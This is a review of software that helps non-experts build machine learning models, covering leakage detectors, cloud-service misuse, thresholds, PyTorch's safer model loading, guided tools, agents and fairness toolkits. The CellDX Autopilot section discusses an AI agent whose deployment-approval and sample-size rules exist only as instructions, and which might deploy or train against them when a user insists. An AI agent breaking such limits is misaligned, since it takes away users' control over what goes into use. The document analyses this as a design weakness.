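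The 648 papers can't be used to estimate how common such problems are in science as a whole, because reviewers choose which topics to examine and some entries don't say how many papers the reviewers read. The largest entry is a review of legal studies, which found problems in 156 of 171 papers, including columns that the models should not have used, data from the wrong period and related records on both sides of the train-test split. The detector by Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues does not check for any of these three problems.

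Some leakage does little damage. *Which Leakage Types Matter* (Roth, 2026) compared specific, deliberate mistakes with a correct procedure on 2,047 public data sets, most of them small or medium-sized. It measured performance by *AUC*, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

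| Mistake | Average rise in AUC | Can static analysis find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling or similar preparation before the split | at most 0.005 | Yes |
| Choosing the best of several models by test score | 0.040 | Only if the code contains every attempt |
| Repeating the work with ten random seeds and reporting the best | 0.045 | Only if the code contains every attempt |
| Splitting records at random when they change over time | 0.023 where the change is real | No |

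A *random seed* is a number that determines how the program shuffles the records. The mistake in the four-line program is nearly harmless because scaling before the split barely changes the average used. If the clinic's 1,600 training patients have an average age of 54 and its 400 test patients an average of 55, the program scales with 54.2 instead of 54.

Choosing columns before splitting the data can make a model look more accurate than it is. Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues give an example with 200 records and 10,000 columns of random numbers. Their program picks the 25 columns that best match the outcome before it splits the data, then reports an accuracy of 76%, although nothing can predict a random outcome better than 50% of the time. Roth found that choosing columns too early had a larger effect when a data set had many columns for its size.

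Roth's findings call for some caution because Roth develops software that prevents the mistakes found to be most harmful. But Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues also saw little or no change in accuracy when they corrected some of the notebooks in their collection. A detector that gives the same warning for every kind of leakage could therefore lead a non-expert to spend time fixing the scaling and still pick the best of 20 models by test score.

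### Code that AI assistants write

Many non-experts now have an AI system write the code, as Lavingia partly did at the VA. Roth (2026) argues in *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows* that these systems will repeatedly evaluate models on the test data because most of the examples they learned from do so. That is plausible given how many notebooks contain data leakage, but Roth offers no measurements to support it.

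*MLE-STAR* (2025) presents an AI system that builds machine learning models by itself, and reports that scripts written by language models risk using test data when they prepare the training data. Before running any script, the system therefore extracts the data preparation code and gives it to another language model, which checks it for leakage and rewrites it if necessary. The user does not have to request or understand this check. Such a checker could in principle also use column names and a description of the task, which static analysis ignores, but it may make mistakes of its own.

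*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) describes a way to detect whether an AI system has used test data that doesn't require reading the system's code. The researchers start with an error-free data set and randomly make a known share of the answers wrong. If 10% of the test answers are wrong, a model that hasn't used them should agree with at most about 90% of them, so a score well above that suggests that the system used the test answers. The clinic could add wrong answers to its own records in the same way, but the method would detect only severe leakage. If leakage raised a model's score from 75% to 85%, for example, the score would still be below the 90% ceiling.

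### Misuse of cloud services

Programmers can also rent a model from a cloud provider such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft and send it data over the internet. *Are Machine Learning Cloud APIs Used Correctly?* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2021) examined 360 open-source projects that used Google's and Amazon's services and described eight common misuses. *A Comprehensive Multi-Vocal Empirical Study of ML Cloud Service Misuses* (Ben Amor, Abdellatif and Ghaleb, 2025) reports that 69% of projects using these services contained misuses that affected how the projects worked or what they cost.

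One journal app misused a Google service that estimates the mood of a text. The service returns a score for how positive or negative the text is and a second number for how strong the emotion is. Programmers need both, because a score near zero can mean either a neutral text or a mixture of strong positive and negative feelings. The app used only the score to tell people that they "might not be going through the best of time".

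Ben Amor, Selvanayagam and colleagues (2026), in *MLmisFinder*, present a program that looks for seven misuses in Python projects. It lists the libraries that a project imports, works out which functions call which others, and applies one rule per misuse. Three people also searched 107 projects by hand and found 340 misuses, which the researchers used to measure the program's accuracy. They then ran it on 817 open-source projects:

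| What triggers a warning | Precision | Recall | Share of 817 projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No software that monitors drift | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| No check that training and test data have the same schema | 99% | 100% | 97% |
| Sending items one at a time when the service accepts batches | 90% | 90% | 48% |
| No handling of the service's limit on requests | 100% | 92.6% | 36% |
| Training without a rule for when to stop | 81% | 100% | 24% |
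| Training without saving progress, or never restoring it | 80% | 100% | 17% |
| Using only part of an output that needs several values | 100% | 76.2% | 1.5% |

The top two shares come from 803 and 789 projects. The paper's introduction gives them as 97% and 96%.

Ben Amor and colleagues report an overall precision of 96.7% and a recall of 97%. The plain averages across the seven rules are 92.9% and 94.1%, so the overall figures probably give more weight to the common misuses. The two most common are also the easiest to detect, because the program mainly has to check whether something is missing. If the 107 projects resemble the 817, a program that flagged every project for not monitoring drift, without reading any code, would be right about 98% of the time. The rule for misread outputs, which is a harder test, found about three quarters of the cases and gave no false positives. The tool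 by Wan and colleagues had a precision of 17.3% and a recall of 56.2% on the 68 projects it could process.

Most of the seven rules are about wasted time and money. The kind of mistake the journal app made was the rarest, but it is also the most likely to mislead the people a system affects.

The 98% can't be taken as the share of working systems that lack drift monitoring, because GitHub holds many demonstrations and exercises that nobody needs to monitor. In their 2025 study, Ben Amor and colleagues read 377 projects drawn from a similar search, and only 87 were left after they removed toy projects, the providers' own toolkits and projects that only mentioned a service. For the 817 projects, they relied on an automatic filter. The researchers acknowledge that a company can also switch on monitoring on the provider's website, which leaves no trace in the code, and that simple projects may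 not need a schema check.

The 2025 study also included a survey of people who work with these services. The researchers invited 421 people and got 50 responses, mostly from machine-learning engineers and data scientists. The results suggest a less extreme picture. Of the respondents who considered a lack of drift monitoring a misuse, 26% had seen this in most of their projects and 58% in some. Asked to pick the causes of misuse in general from a list, 58% chose a lack of understanding of what the services can do, 50% a lack of documentation, 44% poor code review and 34% tight deadlines. Nobody added a cause of their own.

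For nine of the 20 misuses in the survey, more experienced people reported encountering them more often. They may work on more complicated projects, and they may also notice problems that beginners overlook. The most popular remedy, which 66% chose, was to keep up with best practices. That is reasonable advice for an engineer, but it requires knowledge that non-experts lack.

### Getting someone to run the check

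Even a good detector helps only if somebody uses it. *LeakageDetector 2.0* (Truong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) turned the static analysis of notebooks into an extension for Visual Studio Code, a popular program for writing code. The extension lists the problems, marks the lines in red and offers to rewrite them. But the user first has to install it, choose how it should run and click a button to start the analysis, which only someone who already suspects leakage is likely to do.

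Accepting the suggested correction also takes some understanding. When a program has used its test data too often, the extension inserts a placeholder command to load new test data, but the user has to find that data. A clinic that has already used all 2,000 of its records may have none left. Truong and colleagues asked three student volunteers to try the extension. The students were very satisfied with it, but this is weak evidence that a non-expert would install it or make the right corrections.

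The library in Roth's *Grammar* blocks wrong steps instead of warning about them. It trains only on data that the user has split with the library, and it allows one final test on each set of test data. A second attempt produces an error message. These rules are on by default, so they also protect people who have never heard of leakage. But the user can get another final test by restarting the program or splitting the same records again with a different random seed. A non-expert who sees the error message might well do this without realising that it defeats the purpose of the limit. The library also can't recognise the antibiotics column. Roth has not yet tested whether people who use the library make fewer mistakes, and says that the rules could be correct but have no effect in practice.

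Ben Amor and colleagues suggest that GitHub could run a misuse detector whenever a programmer submits code. This would reach programmers who would never look for such a tool, although they would still have to understand its warnings. It would not reach a clinic manager who builds a model by clicking through menus, because the manager never submits code. In that case, the tool that builds the model has to include the check.

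## Defaults and guided workflows in model-building tools

A clinic manager who builds a model by clicking through menus still ends up with a data split, a learning algorithm and a cut-off. The maker of the tool chose them, and they apply unless the manager opens the settings. Programmers rely on such defaults too. The four-line Python program that scaled the clinic's records too early contains no settings at all, so scikit-learn used its own:

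| Setting | Default | Effect on the clinic's 2,000 records |
|---|---|---|
| Data split | A random 25% become test data | The 500 test records should include 25 infections, but by chance could have 17 or 33 |
| Regularisation | A moderate penalty on large weights | Depends on the units, so a column in grams counts differently from one in kilograms |
| Metric | Accuracy | A model that flags nobody scores about 95% |
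| Decision threshold | 50% | A patient with a 30% risk of infection counts as a "no" |

*Regularisation* penalises complexity in a model so that it memorises fewer accidents of the training data. Defaults like this are reasonable for a library that has to work for everybody, but its designers can't know how rare infections are in a particular clinic, or how bad it is to miss one.

### When the 50% cut-off is wrong

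Suppose the manager considers a missed infection ten times as bad as a needless phone call. If a patient's risk is *p*, leaving the patient unflagged costs 10 × *p* on average, measured in needless calls. Flagging the patient costs 1 − *p*, because the call is needless whenever no infection follows. Flagging is cheaper when

10*p* > 1 − *p*, which means *p* > 1/11, or about 9%.

In general, the best threshold is the harm from a false alarm divided by the combined harm from a false alarm and a missed case. It is 50% only if the two errors are equally bad.

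Take 1,000 future patients: 700 with a 1% risk, 200 with 5%, 60 with 20%, 30 with 40% and 10 with 90%. On average, 50 of them will get an infection. The same model then gives very different results at different cut-offs:

| Cut-off | Infections caught (of 50) | Needless calls | Total cost | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9 | 1 | 411 | 95.8% |
| 9% | 33 | 67 | 237 | 91.6% |
| 3% | 43 | 257 | 327 | 73.6% |

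Moving the cut-off from 50% to 9% lowers the cost by more than 40% without retraining. It also lowers accuracy, so a manager who tracks accuracy would probably move the cut-off back.

The formula works only if the model's probabilities are *calibrated*, which means that about 20% of the patients given a 20% risk do get an infection. Some tools have another common setting that can ruin calibration by repeating the rare cases during training until both outcomes are equally frequent. For the clinic, this multiplies the predicted odds of infection by 19, so a patient with a true risk of 9% is given a risk of about 66%. A manager who applied the 9% rule to this model would flag all 1,000 patients, because even those with a true risk of 1% would be given a risk of 16%.

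A tool could spare the manager this calculation by asking how many needless calls are as bad as one missed infection. It could then check the model's calibration on held-out data and set the cut-off itself. Requiring the manager to answer the question seems better than supplying any default, since the right answer depends on the clinic.

### Steps that a tool enforces

Users can change a default, but they cannot turn off an enforced step. Enforcement suits rules that hardly anyone has a good reason to break, such as splitting the data before calculating averages from them. *Designing Accessible and Rigorous ML Experiments* describes AI Sandbox, a no-code tool whose experiment builder requires users to follow a fixed sequence that begins with the split, to prevent leakage.

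The rule applies only inside that builder. Users prepare their data in a separate part of AI Sandbox, where they can transform and combine records before the builder receives them. If they fill in patients' missing weights there with the average across all patients, they have probably already leaked information from the future test data into the training data.

### How PyTorch changed a default

Many deployers download a finished model instead of training one, and for years opening the file could be dangerous. PyTorch, a free library for deep learning, saves models with Python's *pickle* format. A pickle file is a list of instructions that Python carries out to rebuild the saved object. The instructions can call almost any function, including one that runs commands on the user's computer. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites discoveries of malicious files on Hugging Face,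 the largest site for sharing models. Some of these files steal login details or give an attacker remote control.

PyTorch had offered a restricted loader since November 2022, but users had to know about it and switch it on with the setting `weights_only=True`. It accepts only plain data, such as the model's numbers, and calls only functions on a short approved list. PyTorch made it the default in version 2.6, announced on 29 January 2025, as a security improvement that would break some existing code (PyTorch, 2025).

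PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki had explained beforehand in *BC-Breaking Change* that files with only a model's numbers would still load, but files containing a whole model object would fail. To load some other contents, such as arrays from the library NumPy, users would have to approve the missing functions one by one. They could also restore the old behaviour by setting `weights_only=False`.

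Kellas and colleagues measured how often the restricted loader refuses popular models. They were able to analyse 1,426 of the 1,500 most popular Hugging Face repositories that offered models only as pickle files. In 219 of these (15.4%), at least one model needed a function not on the approved list. People had downloaded those repositories 79.6 million times in a month. The functions often came from well-known libraries, so a refusal is little evidence that a file is malicious.

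When PyTorch fails to load a trained model, users may have to decide for themselves whether to set `weights_only` to `False`. One user posted the error message on PyTorch's forum under the title *UnpicklingError when loading a trained model*. According to the message, changing the setting will probably work, but people should do it only if they trust the source. A non-expert with a deadline may still notice mainly that changing one word makes the error disappear.

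Approving functions one by one can be tedious. In *Exception when calling fit()*, a user of the forecasting library NeuralProphet describes a program that could not reopen a file it had just written. The list of approved functions kept growing, and the user eventually moved to other libraries. Some programmers remove the protection for everyone who uses their code. vviitani-amd proposed adding `weights_only=False` to one project so that it would work as before. Kellas and colleagues found that flair, a library for analysing text, switches off the restricted loader inside its own loading function, so its users get the old behaviour without having chosen it.

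PyTorch has also kept some exceptions. For compatibility, its reinforcement-learning library still loads files in an older format without the restriction, according to the library's help page *load_checkpoint*.

Even with the setting on, the protection is incomplete. Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* describes a flaw in the restricted loader that let a malicious file corrupt the computer's memory and possibly run code. PyTorch 2.10 fixed the flaw, but users of older versions remain exposed until they update. PyTorch's *torch.load* help page still warns users never to load data from an untrusted source.

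The setting may also make people feel safer than they are. In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) showed short loading scripts to 53 people who had loaded or shared models and asked how comfortable they would be running them. Keras, another deep-learning library, has a similar setting called `safe_mode`.

| Setting | Comfort when off (of 10) | Comfort when on | Worried about hidden code when off | Worried when on |
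|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch `weights_only` | 5.9 | 7.0 | 28 people | 13 people |
| Keras `safe_mode` | 4.5 | 7.8 | 44 people | 8 people |

Some of this extra comfort is justified, because both settings block simple attacks. But Digregorio and colleagues found six new ways to run hidden code through Keras and a library called Skops, some of which worked with safe mode on. The word "safe" may explain why the Keras setting reassured people more. The comparison can't prove this, because participants also learned that the PyTorch setting would require them to get part of the model's code separately. Most participants worked in machine learning or cybersecurity, and non-experts might trust such a label even more.

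In March 2026, PyTorch made a related change to a function that downloads a model and code from a public repository. The function used to print a warning about untrusted repositories and run the code anyway. Since version 2.11, it has required the user to confirm first. This stops code from running unnoticed, but the user still has to judge whether the repository is trustworthy.

Kellas and colleagues' own program, PickleBall, removes more of that judgement. It analyses the source code of the library that created a model, works out which functions a normal model from that library needs, and allows only those. In a test it blocked all 84 malicious models and loaded 79.8% of 252 harmless ones. PyTorch's restricted loader loaded 22% fewer of the harmless models. PickleBall still failed to load about a fifth of the harmless models, and users of such models would face the same temptation to switch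 the protection off.

### Guidance for people who build their own models

Guided tools leave the choices to the user but give advice along the way. Detjen and colleagues tested *mlguide*, the advice component of their tool AI Sandbox. The user describes the problem, for example how many records there are and how rare the outcome is. The tool then ranks suitable methods in tables based on published research.

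The 18 participants were mostly students in technical fields, with an average of 1.5 years of experience in machine learning. They had to plan a model that predicts strokes for a hospital, where missing a high-risk patient is worse than a false alarm. The researchers had planted errors in a public data set:

- They copied 100 records.
- They added a column for survival three months after the stroke, which was blank for everyone who had not had one.
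- They changed the missing values for body mass index so that only stroke patients had any.
- They repeated the information on age and employment in extra columns.

Participants saw an excerpt and a summary of each column. They first put the steps of a workflow in order and answered six questions about specific methods, using any help they liked, including ChatGPT. Then they watched a tutorial on mlguide, used the tool and corrected their answers.

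The average workflow score rose from 5.67 to 7.78, a small gain from a low starting point. The paper lists eleven required steps worth two points each, so a perfect workflow would score 22. Adding a missing step raised the score by three points because it also removed a penalty, which means the average improvement was equivalent to less than one added step.

Answers to the questions about methods did not improve significantly. For example, participants were no more likely to choose a suitable metric, although they were told in the task which error was worse. Plain accuracy earned three of eight points on the quiz, and measures that take into account how bad each kind of error is earned all eight.

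More experienced participants gained more from the guidance. Detjen and colleagues suggest that people need some background to interpret the recommendations. If so, the people who most need this kind of advice benefit least from it, and a clinic manager would probably gain less than these students did.

All participants worked first without mlguide and then with it, and none revised their answers without it, so some of the gain may come from having another 25 minutes to look over the same work. The lack of improvement on the method questions is also uncertain. The researchers calculated that 16 people would be enough to detect a small effect, but a standard paired comparison would need about 90 to detect the effect size they assumed.

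In a second experiment, the same people used AI Sandbox and Google Colab, an online notebook for writing Python, in random order. They found the visual AI Sandbox more stimulating, rating it 1.28 against 0.16 for Colab on a scale from −3 to 3. Their workload with each tool and their willingness to use it did not differ significantly. The experiment did not compare the quality of the resulting models, so it can't show whether the fixed sequence in AI Sandbox prevents mistakes.

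An earlier experiment at Microsoft did measure the models that novices built. Wall, Ghorashi and Ramos (2019), in *Using Expert Patterns in Assisted Interactive Machine Learning*, studied *machine teaching*, in which someone who knows the subject trains a model by labelling examples and explaining the labels. Their tool, MATE, contained 90,000 news articles and blog posts. Users searched for articles, marked whether each was about a topic, and wrote lists of keywords as explanations. MATE retrained the model as they went.

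The researchers first watched six experienced users and turned their habits into advice, such as labelling ten positive examples and then looking at random articles. They then gave 24 novices about 15 minutes of training videos and a quiz they had to pass. Each novice had 45 minutes to build a model that recognises articles about travel, with or without the advice. Three experts did the same task without the advice.

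| Group | Median F1 score | Average number of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.29 | 91 |
| Novices with advice | 0.24 | 72 |
| Novices without advice | 0.22 | 64 |

The *F1 score* combines precision and recall and runs from 0 to 1. A model that finds 24% of the travel articles, and is right about 24% of those it flags, scores 0.24. Wall and colleagues conclude that novices came close to experts. Their scores were close, but all the models were poor, and three experts are too few for a reliable comparison. The researchers had not expected good models after only 45 minutes.

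The difference between novices with and without advice could easily be due to chance. A hidden researcher, rather than working software, watched the screen and sent the advice according to fixed rules.

Tool designers may learn more from what MATE displayed. Its main panel showed how well the model predicted the articles the user had already labelled. Novices without advice often reached a perfect fit on these and then wondered what to do next, while their models did badly on the full collection. MATE had no separate test set. Its advice suggested checking ten unseen articles that the model had flagged as travel, but this reveals only false alarms, not the travel articles the model missed. Showing results on a random held-back sample first would have given the novices a reason to continue.

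### Automated model building and agents

Automated model building, often called *AutoML*, replaces many defaults with a search. The software trains models with different algorithms and settings and keeps the one with the best score. The user no longer has to choose the strength of regularisation, for example, but the default metric matters more because the search depends on it. If that metric is accuracy, then among the clinic's three earlier models, the useless model A scores the same as model B, and the software will never select model C.

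*CellDX AI Autopilot* (Pchelnikov and Pchelnikov, 2026) describes a system in which an AI agent runs such a search. The system, from the company HistAI, is for pathologists, who diagnose diseases from tissue samples. It comes with data from more than 66,000 digitised microscope slides.

1. The pathologist describes the task in ordinary language, such as telling two types of breast cancer apart.
2. The agent checks which slides are available and proposes a plan, which the pathologist can change.
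3. The software tunes the settings two at a time, which takes about 30 trial models instead of nearly 1,000. It can then compare four kinds of model.
4. The agent explains the results and asks whether to put the model into use.

The agent gets its rules from written documents called *skills*. One rule is not to train a model with fewer than 20 samples per class, here meaning per type of cancer. Another is never to deploy a model without the user's explicit approval. The paper calls these rules guardrails, but they work differently from rules in the training code:

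| Rule | Where it is |
|---|---|
| At least 20 samples per class | Instructions to the agent |
| The user's approval before deployment | Instructions to the agent |
| A separate test set if there are enough slides | Instructions to the agent |
| Repeat the rarer class if the imbalance exceeds 1.5 to 1 | Training code |
| Save the best version of the model during training | Training code |

Deployment requires a separate command, so a model doesn't go into use automatically when training finishes. But the agent issues that command, and the paper doesn't describe any software check that a person has approved it. Pchelnikov and Pchelnikov acknowledge that the skills provide no "formal guarantees". An agent would probably follow such simple rules most of the time, but might break them when a pathologist with 15 slides insists on trying anyway. HistAI could have the server count the slides and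 reject the job if there are too few, and could require approval through a button that the agent has no permission to press.

The paper reports no test of how often agents follow the rules, no study with pathologists and no accuracy figures for any model trained this way. A comparison with expert-configured models is still under way.

Even if the agent followed its instructions perfectly, it would have no final test set at the minimum of 20 slides per class. The instructions ask for a test set only if 15% of the slides gives at least five per class, which takes 34 slides per class. (They specify a split of 75%, 15% and 15%, which adds up to 105%, so at least one number must be wrong.) With fewer slides, the agent uses 80% for training and 20% for choosing between models. At 20 per class, it would have only four slides from each class for choosing. A model that ranked slides at random would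 separate the two groups of four perfectly one time in 70. The paper gives 33 as a typical number of trials, and among 33 such models, the chance that at least one looks perfect is 38%.

The agent has to tell the pathologist that a model built from such a small set has no independent test result. HistAI could run a fairly small study to find out whether a pathologist without training in machine learning would then distrust a perfect score.

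## Whether fairness and explanation toolkits help the people who use them

A model built with a well-designed tool may still treat some people worse than others, or rely on facts it shouldn't. Free software can help check for both. *Fairness toolkits* compare a model's results across groups of people, and *explanation tools* estimate how much each fact about a person contributed to a prediction. Both produce numbers and charts that somebody has to interpret.

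### What a fairness toolkit computes

Two of the best-known fairness toolkits are AI Fairness 360 (AIF360), from IBM, and Fairlearn, which Microsoft started and a community of developers now maintains. Both are Python libraries, and they work in much the same way:

1. The user supplies the model's predictions, what actually happened, and a label for each person's group, such as their sex.
2. The toolkit counts the right and wrong predictions in each group and calculates measures of fairness from the counts.
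3. If the user asks for a correction, the toolkit changes the training data, the training itself or the finished model's predictions.

Suppose a bank tests a model on 100 past borrowers from group A and 100 from group B. In group A, 80 repaid their loans, and in group B, 50 did. The model would have approved 50 people in each group, including 48 who repaid in group A and 45 in group B.

| Measure | Group A | Group B | Gap |
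|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| False negative rate (repaid, but the model says no) | 40% | 10% | 30 points |
| False positive rate (did not repay, but the model says yes) | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| Accuracy | 66% | 90% | 24 points |

The model approves both groups at the same rate, but it turns down 40% of the reliable borrowers in group A (32 of 80) and 10% of those in group B (5 of 50). A toolkit can calculate both measures correctly, and whether the model looks fair will still depend on which one the user checks. *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2022) studied AIF360 when it offered more than 70 measures. With that many, a user who wants a passing score has a good chance of finding one.

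Corrections have the same problem. A toolkit can lower the cut-off for group A until its false negative rate is also 10%. Suppose the model then approves 78 people in group A, 72 of whom repaid. This closes the gap in false negative rates but opens gaps in approval rates (78% for group A and 50% for group B) and false positive rates (30% and 10%). The bank also now treats two people with the same score differently because of their group, which *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?* (Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues, 2023) describes as direct discrimination. One practitioner interviewed for the paper thought it would be a problem for a company to admit in public that it changes a model's outputs afterwards.

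Another correction, *reweighing*, gives some training records more weight than others. On the bank's 200 records, it would count each repaid loan 1.3 times in group B and about 0.8 times in group A. It would adjust the unpaid loans the other way, so that both groups appear to repay 65% of the time. Whether that is sensible depends on why the repayment rates differed, which the toolkit has no data on.

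### How people judge fairness without a toolkit

Johnson, Bartola and colleagues (2023), in *Fairkit, fairkit, on the wall, who's the fairest of them all?*, compared three tools in a study with 54 software engineering students. One was their own toolkit, Fairkit-learn, which builds on AIF360 and the general library scikit-learn. It trains many models and displays only those for which more fairness would mean less accuracy, and vice versa. In an example with data on criminal reoffending, it reduced about 80 models to seven. Accepting 63% accuracy instead of 68% raised the fairness score from 45% to 69%.

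For a homework assignment, each student used Fairkit-learn, AIF360 and plain scikit-learn on public data sets. With each tool, they had to find the most accurate model, the fairest model and the best compromise between accuracy and fairness.

Scikit-learn had no fairness measures, so students who used it had to improvise. Of the 25 who used some metric to judge fairness, 21 relied on accuracy or something related to it. Eight of them thought a model was fair because its accuracy was high, and three because its accuracy was low. Fifteen students made an "educated guess". In the bank example, the overall accuracy of 78% doesn't show that most of the errors fall on group A. These students were trying to be fair but had no good way to measure fairness, which is probably the best argument for giving people a toolkit.

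The students found the fairest models with AIF360 and the best compromises between fairness and accuracy with Fairkit-learn. Johnson and colleagues also write that Fairkit-learn users can select models up to 67% fairer and 10% more accurate than those they would probably train with scikit-learn. Johnson and colleagues seem to have used scikit-learn's default models for that comparison, which nobody had tried to make fair.

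The researchers also scored the models by the same kinds of measures the toolkits displayed. The study therefore provides evidence that people can improve a model's score on a measure they are shown, but little evidence about whether they would pick a suitable measure themselves. Outside such a study, the user has to specify the types of model, the measures, the group to protect and the cut-off for a "yes", as Johnson and Brun (2022) explain in *Fairkit-learn*.

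Balayn and colleagues studied how learning about a toolkit changed people's thinking. Ten of their 30 participants worked with machine learning but had no practical experience with fairness methods. These ten first planned a model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. After a tutorial on Fairlearn or AIF360, they planned a second model to predict how much people would use medical services.

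Participants did not readily think about fairness in the first task. In the second, they discussed whether the model's outputs might be unfair and how to weigh fairness against accuracy. The tutorial may not be the only cause of this change, because the interviewers also asked about possible harms. One participant said the discussion as a whole had changed their view more than the toolkit had.

### Copied code and passing scores

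Deng and colleagues observed 11 practitioners who had encountered fairness problems at work but had never used a fairness toolkit. They averaged three years of machine learning experience. Each built a model to predict which pupils in Portuguese schools needed extra tutoring, spent about half an hour exploring Fairlearn and AIF360 while describing their thoughts aloud, and then tried to apply one of the toolkits.

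Most copied code from the toolkits' examples. Only one tried to reason through the implications of choosing a particular measure or sensitive characteristic. Seven had planned to predict a number, such as a grade, but five of these switched to a yes-or-no prediction because the toolkits supported it better.

Nine of the 11 assumed that sex was a sensitive characteristic, and seven of those tried to make the model fair by removing or ignoring columns such as sex or address. This often fails because other columns can act as *proxies* that carry much of the same information. None of the seven considered proxies. Deleting the column from the records also makes the problem harder to find, because a toolkit can't compare groups without the labels.

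The time limit may have encouraged shortcuts, but participants said they would do the same at work. Deng and colleagues also ran an online survey, in which 14 of the 24 practitioners who answered the relevant question agreed that they would look for the fastest available solution. More encouragingly, 32 of 39 respondents said they would explore a toolkit to learn the concepts and terms of fairness.

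Balayn and colleagues found that 12 of their 30 participants used toolkits uncritically, either calculating every available measure without considering what it meant or accepting a model once some measure, often picked arbitrarily, reached a certain value. This was true of six of the 10 newcomers to fairness, four of the nine people with some experience and two of the 11 with the most. All 10 participants who had discussed fairness with researchers or with colleagues from other fields judged measures by the task at hand. They may have been more careful people to begin with, but the pattern suggests that people learn something from such discussions that they don't learn from running the code.

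The evidence that toolkits narrow people's idea of fairness is weaker. Just over half of the more experienced participants raised concerns of this kind, but those are opinions about other users. Balayn and colleagues found no sign that toolkits made people think more or less about harms beyond unfair outputs. Their second task was for an insurance company that wanted to optimise its prices. No measure in a toolkit can determine whether an insurer should charge people more because a model expects them to need care, but many people might not have considered that question without the toolkit either.

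A dashboard can also reassure people too easily. One of Deng and colleagues' participants was uncomfortable because they couldn't see what Fairlearn was doing to the data, and felt more at ease as soon as they saw its dashboard. The dashboard made the results easier to inspect without making the model fairer.

### Warnings that appear unasked

Toolkits usually help only people who decide to run them, and only once a model exists. In *JupyterLab in Retrograde*, Harrison, Bryson and colleagues (2024) tested Retrograde, a program that warns people while they work. It tracks changes to the data in a notebook, including earlier versions, so if someone deletes the race column, it can usually still find the race labels and compare the model's errors across racial groups.

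The researchers recruited 51 people with data science skills and gave them two hours and $80 to build a model that would approve or reject loans without human oversight. In the invented data, the lender had approved 60% of white applicants and 13% of Black applicants, and incomes were often missing for women whose loans it had approved. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see Retrograde's notifications throughout, only near the end, or never.

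| Result, with 17 people in each condition | Never | Near the end | Throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used race or gender to predict | 12 | 11 | 5 |
| Used ZIP code, a proxy for race | 9 | 11 | 8 |
| Used a command that drops rows with missing data | 15 | 13 | 11 |
| Filled in missing values | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| Average gap in F1 score between racial groups | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Said fairness concerns outweighed the model's usefulness | 2 | 5 | 8 |

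None of the 34 people who worked without early notifications calculated the model's errors by group themselves or checked whether missing data followed a demographic pattern. Even people with suitable training therefore missed problems that software could find.

Harrison and colleagues did not test the differences statistically because the groups were small. If the notifications had no effect, a gap as large as 12 against 5 would occur about 4% of the time, and the difference in F1 gaps even less often. The differences for ZIP codes and missing data could easily be due to chance. The result also depends on the measure, as in the bank example. The average gap in false positive rates between racial groups was 0.16 both for people who saw notifications throughout and for those who never saw any.

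The timing of the warnings seems to matter. Eleven of the 17 people who saw them near the end still used race or gender, and one said they had not fully taken the notifications into account because they only appeared then. By then, participants had already cleaned the data and trained a model, and would have had to redo that work. The difference between 11 and 5 is only suggestive, since chance alone would produce one that large about 8% of the time.

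People who saw notifications were also less comfortable deploying their model, so information about fairness doesn't necessarily create false confidence. One reason may be that Retrograde pointed out possible problems and left users to judge them, whereas a passing score looks like a reason to stop checking.

Some participants understood a warning and ignored it. One knew that keeping race and gender in the model was a problem but kept them because they improved accuracy. Others did not know how to respond, including one who learned that more data were missing for women, filled in the gaps, and felt that this was not enough but had no better idea. Retrograde also reported links between missing data and race or gender that would appear by chance up to 20% of the time, so a data set with many columns would produce many false alarms. A data scientist can investigate these, but a clinic manager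 might worry about all of them or learn to ignore them.

### What explanation tools add

A widely used explanation method, SHAP, divides a prediction among the facts that went into it. Suppose the clinic's model predicts an infection risk of 5% for the average patient and 30% for a 70-year-old with diabetes. The software estimates what the model would predict if it had only some of these facts:

| Facts included | Predicted risk |
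|---|---|
| Neither | 5% |
| Age only | 9% |
| Diabetes only | 15% |
| Both | 30% |

If the software adds age first, age raises the risk by 4 points and diabetes by another 21. In the other order, diabetes adds 10 points and age 15. SHAP averages the two orders, so it assigns 9.5 points to age and 15.5 to diabetes. Adding these to the starting 5% gives 30%.

SHAP's numbers describe only how the model arrives at its output. They don't show what causes infection or whether the prediction is right, and they add up just as well for a model that is badly wrong. If the clinic's records include the leaking column for antibiotics, SHAP will show that this column accounts for most of a high prediction. A manager who asks when the doctor prescribed the drug will discover the leak. But another might think it makes medical sense that antibiotics and infections go together, and trust the model more.

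Training doesn't reliably prevent people from misreading these tools. *Eliciting Fairness via Micro-Ethics Embedded Interfaces* cites a 2020 finding by Kaur and colleagues that even data scientists struggle to interpret them correctly. *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* (Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which developers relied on the tools too much.

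Retrograde included a different kind of explanation, which showed how many loan decisions changed when it made small random changes to one or two facts about each applicant. One participant said this helped them choose the best model, while another found it "a bit overwhelming" and had to look elsewhere for help.

A non-expert would probably find the charts at least as hard to read as an expert would, but might be quicker to notice when a reason makes no sense, as the consultants' clients were in Yang and colleagues' study. An explanation tool could help such users by showing which column to question first.

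### How little of the evidence is about non-experts

Most of the people in these studies had training that a clinic manager lacks. Of the 4,771 people who completed Harrison and colleagues' screening survey on one recruitment site, only 207 qualified. The students in Johnson and colleagues' study were closer to the non-experts who program, since about half had never used scikit-learn, but they were taking an advanced software engineering course.

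The most direct evidence about people outside the field comes from Verheyden and colleagues' dashboard experiment. Most participants could name the group that fared worst, even though they understood the fairness measures poorly. Together with the Retrograde results, this suggests that software helps more when it points to a specific problem than when it offers a choice of measures. None of these experiments compared the two approaches with non-experts.

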